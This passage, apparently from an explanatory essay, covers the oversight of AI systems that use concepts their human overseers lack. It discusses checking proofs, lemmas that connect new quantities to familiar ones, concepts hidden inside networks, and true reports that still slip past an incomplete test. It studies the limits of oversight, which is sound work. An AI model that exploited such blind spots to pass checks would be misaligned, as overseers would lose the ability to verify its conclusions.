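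The proposal has not been carried out, and it faces serious obstacles. Communities that share training data might all produce compactness because it appears in that data. Telling a model to ignore what it learned from later mathematics wouldn't recreate the state of the field in 1900, so researchers would have to train models only on older material. They would also have to recognize a familiar concept in an unfamiliar form. Hadari and Koberda would look for a translation that preserves logical consequence in both directions. But failing to find one wouldn't prove that two concepts are different, and whoever compares them already has concepts of their own, which could affect the comparison.

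### Overseeing a system with unfamiliar concepts

An overseer that divides its work into subquestions would face the same translation problem whenever the system it supervises uses concepts that its workers lack. Oversight is easiest when the system's conclusion uses only familiar terms and comes with a formal proof. The workers can then have a checker verify the steps and ignore what the new terms in the proof mean, as reviewers did with the Riemann hypothesis.

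It is harder when the new concept appears in the conclusion. A system might design a plan for an electricity grid and report that the plan keeps a quantity Q below 3. The workers can check the calculation, but they want to know whether the lights will stay on. They should ask for a proof of a separate statement that connects the two, such as "if Q is below 3, no line carries more than its safe load". On the chessboard, the lemma that every domino covers numbers adding up to zero similarly connects the new numbers to dominoes.

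Often the system will have only evidence that Q matters. The workers can then compare Q with what happened on grids they understand, and these comparisons are easy to divide among them. But agreement on familiar grids is a weak reason to trust Q on unusual ones, where people would most want the system's help.

A concept may also exist only inside a neural network, where it guides the system without appearing in its reports. Asvin G. mentions research that tries to turn such internal patterns into explicit definitions, but describes it as a programme without a working algorithm. Until this research succeeds, the workers can't tell which options the system ignored, or why.

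They may also fail to ask the right question. Suppose the workers know about colours but not about counting neighbours, and a system reports that the six-square shape has three black squares and three white ones. The report is true, and the shape passes the only test they know, but dominoes cannot cover it. They could discover this by asking the system to show where the dominoes go, but they would have little reason to ask unless they already suspected their test was incomplete.
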